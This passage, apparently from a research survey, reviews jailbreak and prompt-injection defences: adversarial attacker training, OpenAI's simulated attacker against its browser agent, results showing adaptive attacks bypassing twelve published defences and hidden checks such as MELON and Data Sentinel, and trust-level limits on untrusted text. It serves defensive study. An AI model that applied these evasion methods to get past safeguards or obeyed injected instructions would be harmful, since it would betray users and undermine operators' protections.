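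The attacker also has to vary its attacks. AdvGRPO's attacker increasingly repeated a few approaches that worked, which may explain why its defenders remained weak on DAN. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, a single tactic accounted for 86.3% of the attacks, but no tactic exceeded 30% when both sides learned together. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that joint training didn't prevent repetition, and two techniques for keeping the attacker's output varied didn't solve the problem. They suggest adding outside jailbreaks in many styles to the training, which would hedge against a wrong prediction.

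Removing a model's refusals isn't enough to make it a strong attacker. Such models succeeded at most 55% of the time against GPT-4.1, while AdvGRPO's best attacker succeeded about 90% of the time. That attacker also succeeded 82% to 93% of the time against three models it hadn't trained on. This suggests that a defender can learn something useful from an attacker that isn't tailored to it. But the four collections in the table are fixed, so they don't show what an attacker could do if it were trained against the finished defender.

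### An attacker that simulates the defender

Companies also train deployed systems this way. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company protects an agent that operates a web browser for its user. Attackers can target the agent with prompt injections in the web pages and emails it reads.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack its browser agent. Before settling on an attack, the model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and retest the draft several times. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that work and uses them to improve its other safeguards. The company points out that its attacker has an advantage over outsiders, who can't see the agent's private reasoning.

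Like a level-2 attacker in R2-B2, OpenAI's attacker simulates the defender's response before making a move. It found some strategies that hadn't appeared in the company's tests with human attackers or in outside reports. It can also steer the agent through harmful tasks that take tens or hundreds of steps.

OpenAI gives no success rates from before or after the training. According to Tech Digest's *OpenAI warns prompt injection attacks remain persistent risk for AI browsers*, a spokesperson declined to say whether the new measures had measurably reduced successful attacks. OpenAI's account is good evidence that a simulated attacker can find new weaknesses, but not that training the agent on those weaknesses protects it against the next attacker. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

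### Twelve defences against determined attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, is the broadest test of defences against adaptive attackers. The researchers tested twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. They attacked each one with the method they thought most likely to work, chosen from four approaches: gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and attacks devised by people. More than 500 people took part in the human tests. The researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power and checked the successful attacks by hand.

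None of the defences held:

| Type of defence | Number tested | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Filters that look for attacks | 4 | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
| Hidden checks the attacker isn't supposed to know | 2 | up to 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

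A model trained to resist prompt injections let through 2% of the attacks in a standard collection and 96% of the adaptive ones. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while in every case at least one human attacker succeeded.

The MELON defence runs the model a second time with a harmless dummy task and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions again. An automated search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about this check and 95% with full information. Hiding the defence therefore gave only limited protection against an attacker who could learn from feedback.

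The other hidden check, Data Sentinel, is the closest of the twelve to a level-k defence. Its developers trained a detector against simulated attackers trying to evade it, and reported that it missed almost no attacks. The adaptive attack bypassed it every time, and the model performed the attacker's task about as accurately as it would have with no defence. The most likely explanation is that the simulation hadn't covered the kind of attack that worked.

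*The Attacker Moves Second* compares the failure of training on known attacks with the history of image classifiers. Training made those classifiers meaningfully robust only when it searched for new attacks as the model learned, and only against the kinds of attack included in that search. This favours systems such as Self-RedTeam and AdvGRPO over training on a fixed collection of attacks. But neither system was among the twelve defences the paper tested, so it is unknown whether they would withstand the same attacks.

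The researchers wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all and did not try to measure how much effort it would take, so the high success rates don't mean that most real attacks would succeed. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

### Defences tested only against unaware attackers

Some later papers acknowledge that they leave this test out. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) protects a model by inserting punctuation at selected points in each prompt, which disrupts the precise wording many jailbreaks depend on. An evolutionary search found the rule for where to insert it by trying 50 candidates in each of 105 generations on 230 prompts, which took about 1.2 million model replies. The rule is in effect a best response to a fixed mixture of known attacks.

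Across 33 models and 22 types of jailbreak, the rule reduced the share of severely harmful answers from 49.8% to 26.9%. The average quality score for answers to short harmless questions fell only slightly, from 8.62 to 8.35 out of 10.

Reš and colleagues distinguish three attackers. The first doesn't know about the defence, the second knows that prompts are altered but not how, and the third knows the exact rule and can optimise against it. They tested only the first, and say they don't claim robustness against attackers who adapt. They also note that the attack their defence handled worst already works by repeated optimisation, which is what an informed attacker would probably use. They didn't compare the learned rule with randomly inserted punctuation, so we can't tell from their tests whether the search for a rule was worthwhile. The Parsimonious experiment with R2-B2 lacked the same control.

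### Limiting what untrusted text can do

A different approach is to assume that the attacker will sometimes fool the model, and to make sure that this can't cause a harmful action. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, gives every input a trust level according to where it came from. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's requests, retrieved documents and web pages. A small fixed program outside the model then applies these rules:

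- The highest-ranking instruction decides what task the model performs.
- Anything produced from several inputs gets the trust level of the lowest.
- An action goes ahead only if the inputs requesting it rank high enough.

Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction to send an email, and the model tries to obey it. The system still doesn't send the email, because the request has only the trust level of a web page, however persuasive its wording. Like an equilibrium strategy, this rule gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the defender's beliefs about the attacker.

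Shkolnikov proved this by checking all 8,729 possible configurations of the trust levels up to a certain size and showing that larger ones add nothing new. The proof assumes that the fixed program works correctly and that every input has the right label. In tests, all 20 attempts to trigger an unauthorised action failed, including 12 by attackers who adapted to the defence.

The guarantee covers the model's actions but not the text of its answers. To protect the answers, Shkolnikov uses the model itself to strip commands from untrusted text, then labels each passage with its source. This raised the share of injected instructions that the model resisted from 27% to 94%. Against adaptive attackers, including one with a reconstructed copy of the defence, the share was 87%. With only 30 scenarios for each type of attacker, the drop from 94% could be due to chance. These attackers also had only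 ten attempts per scenario, whereas the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* used far more resources, so 87% is probably an overestimate.

Restricting an agent's actions can also block ones the user wants. For example, a user may want the agent to follow the instructions in a colleague's email, but the fixed program would have to refuse unless someone with enough authority had approved the action. Shkolnikov found that the quality of written answers fell only slightly, but did not measure how well an agent completes tasks that require actions.

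The method also does not solve jailbreaks in which the user wants the harmful text itself, because there is no unauthorised action for the fixed program to block. The defender still has to recognise the request or the answer as harmful, and a simulated attacker can help find the ones it misses.
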